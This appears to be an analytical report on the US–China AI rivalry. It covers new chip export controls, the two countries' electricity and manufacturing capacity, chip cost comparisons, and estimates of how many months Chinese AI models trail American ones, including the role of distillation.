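Some of the new controls deal with smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than usual to be transit points. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports on what they ship. BIS can also act against countries that tolerate evasion, including by restricting imports from them, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia said in November that data centres there would have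 to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Under other provisions, foreign chip factories such as TSMC generally can't treat a designer's advanced chips as exempt from the AI chip controls if the designer is from China, certain other countries or the five countries above, unless BIS has approved the designer. The new checks on a designer's location and ultimate owner should make it harder for Huawei to get TSMC dies through another company, as it did through Sophgo.

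### Will the rule hold?

The rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale says this suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. A data-centre company could argue that BIS has used a regulation to claim a power it had been asking Congress for.

BIS says its ban on chips "for an entity" in China has covered rentals since 2023, according to The National Law Review. If so, many data centres in South-East Asia have been breaking the law for three years while BIS's published advice suggested the rentals were legal. The 90-day grace period is hard to reconcile with this claim, since there would be no lawful business to protect.

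The administration is also divided. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but it unusually said in its press release that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more hawkish, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The officials who decide on licences therefore work for a department whose head may not want the rule.

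Even strict enforcement wouldn't remove the demand for chips. Companies that lose rented chips could turn to Huawei, which has too few to sell, or to smugglers. Beijing could also release the H200s in Hong Kong, which would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents, far more computing power than ByteDance's reported 36,000 Blackwells.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't resolve the dispute over the new rule. China's strongest leverage is probably its control of minerals that American manufacturers need. It had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November. But it had not retaliated by the time Xi Jinping and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect.

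The Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China's account of the talks mentioned more cooperation on AI, and Trump said the next day that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" for it, without giving details. Their earlier summits in 2026 had not settled the chip dispute either. In September, US negotiators kept national-security export controls out of the trade talks, The Korea Times reported.

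Trump also said on November 20 that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, but he warned that China would then make its own. His government still allows H200 sales to the ten approved buyers. Those sales would resume only if Nvidia started shipping again and Beijing let the chips in.

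## Do cheap power and manufacturing capacity make up for weaker chips?

Cheap power and manufacturing capacity don't currently make up for China's weaker chips, because the country already has more electricity than its AI chips can use. American companies, by contrast, are getting chips faster than the grid can connect them. Cheap power lowers the cost of running Huawei's inefficient chips, but it doesn't produce more of them. China's factories could matter more in the long run if AI becomes able to direct physical production.

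### How much power each country has

Chinese power plants generated 10,575 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts US generation at about 4,260 TWh. China's lead in new construction is even larger.

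| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,575 TWh | 4,260 TWh |
| Growth in generation | 4.8% in 2025 | 1.1% expected in 2026 |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | 53 GW |

The American capacity figure comes from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) and covers only utility-scale plants, while the Chinese figure is the net increase in all installed capacity.

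About 80% of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce little for much of the day. But thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, also grew by about 90 GW. American developers plan to add a record 86 GW in 2026, but only 6.3 GW of it is gas. Most of the rest is solar and batteries, which help less when the grid is under the most strain, after sunset. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), counts only the output that a grid operator can rely on from each new plant when supply is tight. By that measure, the United States adds barely 15 GW a year.

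China's generation grew by about 480 TWh in 2025. Spread evenly over the year, that is

480 TWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 55 GW

The world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. One year's growth in China's electricity supply could have powered them almost twice over.

Data centres are a small part of that growth. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that electricity use by China's IT and software services rose 17% in 2025, but services and households together made up only about half of the national increase. In the United States, data centres are likely to be the main source of new demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity added each year to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030.

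### Why American data centres wait

Epoch AI thinks American AI could plausibly need more than 50 GW by 2030, close to 5% of the country's generating capacity. The United States has enough energy over a whole year, but it is hard to get that much power to particular sites at peak hours, and to get it soon.

Grid operators have to study how each new plant will change the flow of power before they connect it. The median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Data centres also wait for power, and the dates they're given are unreliable. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later say they can't deliver it until 2029, because transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive in time. The utilities often pay no penalty for the delay.

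New gas plants won't help quickly. Buyers now wait three to four years for a gas turbine or the large transformer that connects it to the grid, up from about 18 months, so a new plant takes at least four years. Developers have also abandoned about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing connection agreements in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. PJM's latest auction, for 2027 and 2028, left it with a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, short of its 20% target.

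Texas has attracted many of the largest projects, partly because on-site gas plants are easier to permit there. Forecasters expect the state's electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) compares this to adding more than two Californias. Utilities have built on wrong forecasts before, according to the same article. In some congested parts of Texas, planners now count new solar plants as adding nothing to reliable capacity.

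The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI hubs and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). That is one visitor's impression, but Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives a reason to believe it. China has recently added about 100 GW of coal capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run well under half the time, so a new data centre can often use an existing plant.

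### The case that energy decides the contest

A chip without electricity does nothing, and it loses value every month as better chips come out. If American companies can't power the chips they buy, counting shipments overstates their advantage over China. China could install worse chips in larger numbers and burn more coal to power them.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is already the tightest limit on American computing power. AI companies have given similar warnings. Anthropic forecast in 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and OpenAI urged the White House to add 100 GW of capacity a year, according to Rui Ma.

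Rhodium Group calculates that China will have enough spare electricity in 2030 to power 280 GW of data centres, more than twice the capacity it projects for the United States. But Huawei's CloudMatrix system, built from Ascend 910C chips, uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 rack for the same computing power. At that efficiency, 280 GW of Huawei systems would provide about as much computing power as 110 GW of Nvidia systems.

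The 2.5 figure is consistent with other data. Tom's Hardware reports that CloudMatrix runs at roughly 300 PFLOPS and draws nearly four times as much power as the Nvidia system. Nvidia's 72 chips reach about 180 PFLOPS at the same 16-bit precision, so Huawei's system uses nearly four times the power for 1.7 times the speed, or about 2.4 times as much energy per operation.

Even 110 GW would be enough to match the United States, so Rhodium Group concludes that power won't limit China's data centres and expects that chips will. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the need for energy is "downstream" of the need for AI chips. Spare power is useful only to someone who has chips to run. The group also expects the United States to find enough power through 2028, but concedes that China's energy would matter more if advanced AI came in the 2030s.

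### What a year of computing costs

Cheap electricity could still help by making Huawei's chips affordable to run. To see how much, start with the power they need. Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which carries an Ascend 950PR, draws 600 watts, Tom's Hardware reports. It performs 1.56 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, somewhat less than the chip's full 2, so it counts as about 0.39 H100-equivalents. AI processors account for only about 40% of the power used in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. The site therefore needs

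600 / 0.39 / 0.4 ≈ 3,800 watts

for each H100-equivalent. If the 950PR is as inefficient relative to Nvidia as the 910C system, an Nvidia site needs 3,800 / 2.5, or about 1,500 watts.

The example uses the chip prices given earlier. Nvidia servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. A 950PR card cost around 80,000 yuan ($12,000) in September 2026, or about $30,000 per H100-equivalent. The table spreads these prices over four years and excludes interest, buildings and staff. Industrial electricity prices vary by state, province and contract, so the table uses assumed prices of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 4 cents in China, a gap wide enough to fairly test whether cheap power makes up for weaker chips.

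| System | Electricity price | Chip cost per year | Electricity per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8 cents (US) | $4,500 | $1,100 | $5,600 |
| Nvidia | 4 cents (China) | $4,500 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Ascend | 8 cents (US) | $7,500 | $2,700 | $10,200 |
| Ascend | 4 cents (China) | $7,500 | $1,300 | $8,800 |

Cheap power saves the Ascend's owner about $1,300 a year, which offsets most of the $1,600 that its inefficiency would add at American electricity prices. But the Ascend still costs almost 60% more to own and run in China than the Nvidia system does in the United States. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make computing power around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, though the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.

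The two systems' electricity bills would be equal if Chinese power cost 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is the American price divided by 2.5. But even if the electricity were free, the Ascend would cost more in total, at $7,500 a year compared with $5,600 for the Nvidia system.

The result depends much more on the price of the chip than on the price of electricity. In March 2026 the 950PR cost between 50,000 and 70,000 yuan, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). At 50,000 yuan, an H100-equivalent of 950PRs running on Chinese power would cost about $5,800 a year, nearly the same as Nvidia's in the United States. The Ascend 950DT, with its scarce HBM, would cost more than $18,000 a year before electricity. Chinese companies would save far more from a larger supply of chips than from cheaper electricity. The comparison favors Huawei because its card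 prices leave out the rest of the server, which the Nvidia price includes.

Huawei's customers outside China don't get Chinese power prices. Rhodium Group expects data centres with Chinese chips to struggle in countries where electricity is scarce, unless China includes power equipment in the deal.

### When would power become the limit?

Power limits a country when its new chips need more electricity than its new sites can supply. China is far from that point. Huawei's entire output for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, would need

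880,000 × 3.8 kW ≈ 3.3 GW

which is 6% of the 55 GW by which China's average generation grew in 2025. Even Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, would need only 46 to 68 GW at today's efficiency, or about one year's growth.

Nvidia's customers are much closer to being limited by power. The 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will make in 2026 would need about 35 GW, more than the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Some of these chips will go to other countries, but most of the world's AI computing power has so far been in the United States.

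Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues predict that the American grid as a whole will run out of spare reliable capacity by 2027. They expect data-centre construction to continue, with generators on site powering well over half of the new capacity from 2028. These generators, such as fuel cells and gas engines, are much faster to buy and install than a large power plant. Meta has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to the grid.

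On-site power used to be too expensive because customers wanted data centres to work 99.999% of the time, which takes a lot of spare generators. AI companies now accept lower reliability, and many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for only 99%. They can also afford more expensive electricity, since it is a small part of their costs and a two-year delay would lose them billions in revenue.

Other forecasters are less sure that new supply will arrive. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) finds that, if demand is high, the country will build little extra generation by 2030 and will have to run its existing gas and coal plants harder. But Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

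None of these forecasts leaves the United States with less computing power than China. A lack of electricity would cause that only if several things went wrong together. If on-site power failed completely in 2030, data centres would have to share the roughly 20 GW of reliable capacity that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid to gain each year by then. With all of it, they could run another 13 million H100-equivalents at today's efficiency, about the same as Huawei's output in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

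But Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware has been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Four more years at that rate would let the same 20 GW run about 50 million. If power ran short at home, American companies could also put some of their chips in allied countries with spare power. That would create security risks, but it wouldn't give China more chips.

### Factories, equipment and robots

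China also has an advantage in making power equipment. Its factories made 371 GW of power-generation equipment in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China, 38% more than a year earlier and seven times the capacity the United States added. Politics makes it hard for American developers to buy the parts they lack from China, although Rhodium Group thinks Japan and South Korea could expand their production.

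China can put up buildings and power lines quickly, but it has fewer chips to install, and fast construction hasn't yet given it more data centres than the United States. According to Rhodium Group, American AI companies spent ten times as much on data-centre infrastructure as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023.

China's lead in robots is clearer. Chinese factories produced 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 28%. According to a press summary by investingLive (2025), China installed 295,000 in 2024, nearly nine times as many as the United States and more than the rest of the world combined. The production and installation figures cover different years and probably count different machines.

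China is also the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, Rhodium Group reports, and dominates the supply of magnets for robot motors. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open. A humanoid robot may contain around 1,000 simple chips made on older processes, and China already makes 40% of the world's supply of those. Robot bodies therefore depend much less than AI data centres on the advanced nodes that SMIC struggles to make.

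### Would the larger industrial base grow faster?

Today, an economy can't double its factories every year because there are too few skilled people to build and run them. If AI could do the planning and engineering, and robots could do the physical work, that limit would no longer apply. Robots could build more robots, along with the mines, power plants and factories they need.

*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, describes this process. At first, AI makes human workers more productive by telling them what to do. Later, robots replace the workers, and eventually very small machines do the building. The process would start more slowly than AI's own improvement because copying a factory takes longer than copying software. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial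 Explosion* uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year.

China would start with more workers for AI to direct, more robots, and more factories that make parts for robots. If a country has S robots and doubles them every d years, then after t years it has

S × 2^(t/d)

China's ninefold lead equals a little over three doublings (2³ = 8). If both countries doubled their robots every year, the United States would have to start about three years earlier to match China. This estimate uses the ratio of robots installed in one year in place of the ratio of total robots, which could be quite different.

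The formula also shows that a larger base doesn't grow faster just because it is larger. If both countries double at the same speed, China stays nine times ahead. To increase that ratio, it would need a shorter doubling time, which it might have because a factory with nearby suppliers and its own source of magnets has shorter waits for parts. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also considers whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage, and whether a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one.

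Forethought expects industrial growth to rapidly expand the supply of energy and computing power, which could then support further AI development. China could use its robots to build the chip factories it lacks, provided it also solved the lithography and memory problems that more labour alone won't fix.

### What could hold China back

China's most serious difficulty is that the robots can't do all this until the AI exists. The country with more chips would probably have such AI earlier and could run more copies of it to design machines and direct factories. If that let the United States double its robots every six months while China took a year, the United States would erase a ninefold Chinese lead in a little over three years. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* warns that limited computing power could leave China permanently behind if countries stop sharing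 breakthroughs. It adds that censorship and bureaucratic barriers make Chinese data less useful, despite all the video China collects.

China may also struggle to use what it builds. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard worries that AI could worsen China's existing pattern of huge capacity, weak domestic demand and falling prices. Chinese factories ran at only 74.4% of capacity in 2025, and producer prices fell by 2.6%. If other countries refuse to buy the surplus, more automation could leave more factories idle. That would matter less if the government ordered the robots and power plants itself, since it wouldn't need foreign customers.

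The United States also wouldn't have to compete alone. Rhodium Group thinks only a coalition can match China's scale, and the one it envisions includes Japan, South Korea and Germany, which already have large manufacturing industries. China could slow such a coalition by withholding materials. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a licence to trade magnets containing even 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

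The growth rates are speculative. AI Frontiers' yearly doubling assumes that machines can do every job in the physical economy, including mining, construction and repairs. If even a few essential jobs still needed people, or if permits and ore deposits limited expansion, both countries would grow more slowly, and China's existing lead in factories would last longer.

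## How far behind does the chip shortage put Chinese AI models?

China's best AI models trail the best American ones by about four to eight months on most measures. A leading American lab has perhaps ten times as much computing power as a leading Chinese one, which by a simple calculation should produce a longer lag, of about ten months. Part of the difference is probably because some benchmarks overstate how capable Chinese models are, and much of the rest is probably because Chinese labs copy from American models.

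### How much computing power Chinese companies have

China has a larger share of the world's AI computing power than of each year's AI chip production, because companies use chips for several years and Chinese companies get many of theirs from abroad. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Epoch AI found nearly the same split among large computing clusters in May 2025.

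China's share now looks lower. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the 2 million China had at the end of 2025 would be a similar share, roughly 12%.

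The answer also depends on what one counts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at 11%, based on Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips. It measures that share in gigawatts, which overstates China's compute because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, even when a Chinese lab is using them. A share between 10% and 15% seems right for what Chinese companies can use.

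The gap between individual labs is wider. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced AI computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). The lower figure fits the other estimates. A hundredfold gap with OpenAI would leave Lin's team with at most 0.1% of the world's total, or about 17,000 H100-equivalents. That is possible for one team at a company with many cloud customers, but probably not typical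 of China's leading labs.

These labs aren't too poor for a large training run, at least on paper. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so if Horinger ran for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at a third of its peak speed, it would perform

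81,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million / 3 ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations

This is about three times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of what OpenAI used to train GPT-5. In practice, Huawei's software has made such runs difficult.

The shortage hurts more outside the final training run. AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and they also need chips to serve users. Lin said that daily demand already took up the vast majority of his team's computing power. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they couldn't buy nearly as many chips even if the United States lifted export controls.

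### How large is the lag?

The usual measure of the gap is how long ago the best American model was as good as a given Chinese model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long China will need to match today's best American model.

Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu.

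| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber tasks | 4 months |

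The GLM-5.2 figures count from the release of the American model that CAISI judged most similar.

Open-weight models are those anyone can download and run. Their lag behind closed models is an imperfect measure of China's lag behind the United States, because OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. This made little difference in spring 2026, when the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was open-weight. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, as Anthropic thinks they are starting to, the open-weight lag would exaggerate how far behind China is.

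Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag also relies on a lenient test. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Because that score is uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates it many times from random resamples of the results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of these trials. If Epoch AI simply required the open model to have a higher score, the lag would be six months.

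The estimated lag for Kimi K2.6 depends heavily on which US model it is compared with. Kimi came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was then more than eight months old and Gemini 3 Pro was five months old. Either age could be used as the lag, because new models raise the top score in jumps and Kimi's score fell between two of them.

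CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind.

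| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

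V4 Pro nearly kept up on the first three tests, which are public, and fell far behind on the two that developers can't easily train for. Contamination doesn't fully explain this pattern, because the hacking challenges are also public and V4 Pro did worst on those, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. The mathematics tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI is part of the US government, but it committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

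*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of this discrepancy may come from third-party companies running the Chinese models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on servers it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

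Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, briefly seemed to end the lag when it came out in July 2026. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a front-end coding test by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found it significantly weaker than the newest American models on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for open-weight models at 6 to 7 months on its own cyber index, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the leader among them. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

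Kimi K3 may well be as good as any American model at writing web pages and still be half a year behind at hacking. Six to eight months seems a better estimate of the overall gap than four.

### What the chip gap predicts

Labs improve their models by using more computing power and by finding algorithms that need less of it. Effective compute is the product of the two. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower has the same algorithms but only 1/k of the computing power. The follower then has as much effective compute today as the leader had L years ago, when

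g^L = k

and therefore

L = ln(k) / ln(g)

If the leader's computing power grows fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, g is 15. For a tenfold gap in computing power,

ln(10) / ln(15) ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

The formula also works backwards. A lag of four months implies

k = 15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5

so Chinese labs perform as if they had 40% of the leader's computing power instead of 10%.

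Fivefold growth may be too high. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The leading labs' computing power has grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share of it. The table shows the lag for all three growth rates, each combined with threefold progress in algorithms.

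| Gap in computing power | Compute grows 2.5× a year | 3.3× a year | 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 24 months | 20 months |

Slower growth makes the lag longer, because the leader took more time to get from the follower's level to its own. It also makes the observed four-month lag harder to explain. If Lin's upper figure of a hundredfold gap were typical, Chinese models should be about two years behind, but they are clearly closer than that.

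### Why the lag is shorter than predicted

Part of the discrepancy disappears with better measurement. If the true lag is eight months, as CAISI found for DeepSeek, Chinese labs perform as if their disadvantage were sixfold, which isn't far from tenfold. American labs also don't release all their models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu, said in January that the gap might be widening because so many American models are unreleased.

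Counting chips obtained abroad shortens the predicted lag only modestly. If an estimate of the computing gap left out smuggled chips, and these made up a third of China's total, including them would reduce the gap from tenfold to 6.7-fold and the predicted lag from ten months to a little over eight. Estimates based on what labs spend on computing probably already include the chips they rent, so counting those would not narrow the gap further.

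Leaked methods can't explain a lag shorter than ten months, because the formula already assumes both sides have the same algorithms at the same time. Leaks make that assumption roughly true. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and a published model reveals a lot about how its makers built it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs had their own within months. If Chinese labs got each new method six months late, the predicted lag at g = 15 would rise from ten months to almost thirteen.

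Chinese labs could also have better algorithms than American ones. DeepSeek has invented several methods that save computing power, and the chip shortage gives researchers a strong reason to look for more. But to reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computing power to 2.5-fold, Chinese algorithms would have to be four times as efficient as American ones. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that would be a lead of about 15 months. Such a lead is hard to believe when Chinese labs publish so much of their work. Epoch AI also thinks labs with more computing power probably innovate faster, since they can run more experiments and pay higher salaries.

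China could shrink the gap by concentrating its chips. The United States has at least five times as much computing power, but it is divided among many companies, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of it is outside the top labs. In its scenario of the next few years, the AI Futures Project assumed that China would begin pooling 10% of the world's computing power in one national project in 2026, while the leading American company had 15% to 20%. The American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as the Chinese project, and the formula gives a lag of two to three months.

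There's little sign that China has pooled its computing power. After testing a Moonshot model in November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier, and at least five of them have released strong models in 2026. Pooling two-thirds of the computing power China had at the end of 2025 would provide about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than Colossus 2 has now. Chinese companies would have to give up most of the chips that serve their customers, and a mixture of Huawei and Nvidia chips in many different places would be far less useful than one large cluster.

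### Learning from American models

Distillation is the best remaining explanation. A lab sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives it some of the results of the other lab's experiments and training without having to repeat that work. Unlike leaked methods, distillation helps the follower much more than the leader, because the leader has no better model to learn from.

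Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and that distillation and foreign chips keep them close to the frontier. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these labs and wants stricter export controls, but the amounts of data are plausible. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

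How much computing power this saves is uncertain. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen models shows both the benefits and the limits:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

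The 7-billion-parameter model kept almost all of R1's skill in mathematics but lost much of its scientific knowledge, so judging by mathematics scores alone would greatly overestimate what distillation can do. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad capabilities by a factor of several, but less than ten. Labs still have to train reasoning models by trial and error on their own chips.

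Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, gives a rough idea of how much computing power a Chinese lab has saved. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, one-eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier. Kimi scored 148.2, slightly below GPT-5's 150.0. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, they would explain a factor of 1.7 over that time, leaving a factor of six or seven to explain. Distillation could account for a lot of that. But the GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and Kimi's score comes from benchmarks that may overstate its ability.

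Distillation may be one reason benchmarks mislead. A lab that collects answers to the kinds of questions in well-known tests will improve most on those tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for the model's weak results on cyber exploits.

A fourfold saving from distillation would shrink a tenfold gap to 2.5-fold, which matches the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured. If the real lag is six to eight months, a saving of about 1.6 to 2.5 times would be enough to explain it, well within Epoch AI's guess.

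### Will the lag grow?

The measurements show no clear trend so far. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for open-weight models up to October 2025, compared with four in early 2026. Open models then did well in the summer of 2026, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a frontier lab jumps ahead and narrowing as the others copy the advance. If so, China will look closer in a measurement taken just after a Chinese release than in one taken just before it.

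The formula gives a constant lag if the gap in computing power and the growth rate both stay the same, but both are likely to change. American labs are building data centres with millions of chips, while Huawei's share of production is set to stagnate or fall, so the gap will probably widen over the next few years. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI expects the top labs to take a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years, after which their computing power can't grow much faster than chip production. If the labs' computing power grew 2.5 times a year rather than five, a constant tenfold gap would mean a lag of 14 months instead of ten.

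Serving users could widen the gap in computing power for research. Suppose an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one and uses half of them to run its models for users, while the Chinese lab uses 80% of its own. The American lab then has 25 times as much computing power for research, which corresponds to a lag of about 14 months. Publishing model weights eases this problem because foreign companies can run Chinese models on their own chips, but it gives those companies less reason to pay the lab that made the model.

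AI that does research itself could matter most. It needs chips both to run and to test its ideas. The AI Futures Project models a case in which AI multiplies a lab's research talent by 1,000, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans. It finds that progress speeds up only 25 times because the lab doesn't have enough computing power for the experiments. A lab with more chips would therefore benefit more from AI researchers.

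The lag in months could hide this at first. Suppose the United States starts with a tenfold advantage and a ten-month lead, and AI researchers then triple the yearly gain from its algorithms, from 3 times to 9, while China's stays at 3. American effective compute now grows 45 times a year and Chinese 15 times. After a year, the American advantage has grown from 10 times to 30. The backward-looking gap is

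ln(30) / ln(45) ≈ 0.89 years, or 11 months

which is hardly more than before. But China, at its own speed, would need

ln(30) / ln(15) ≈ 1.26 years, or 15 months

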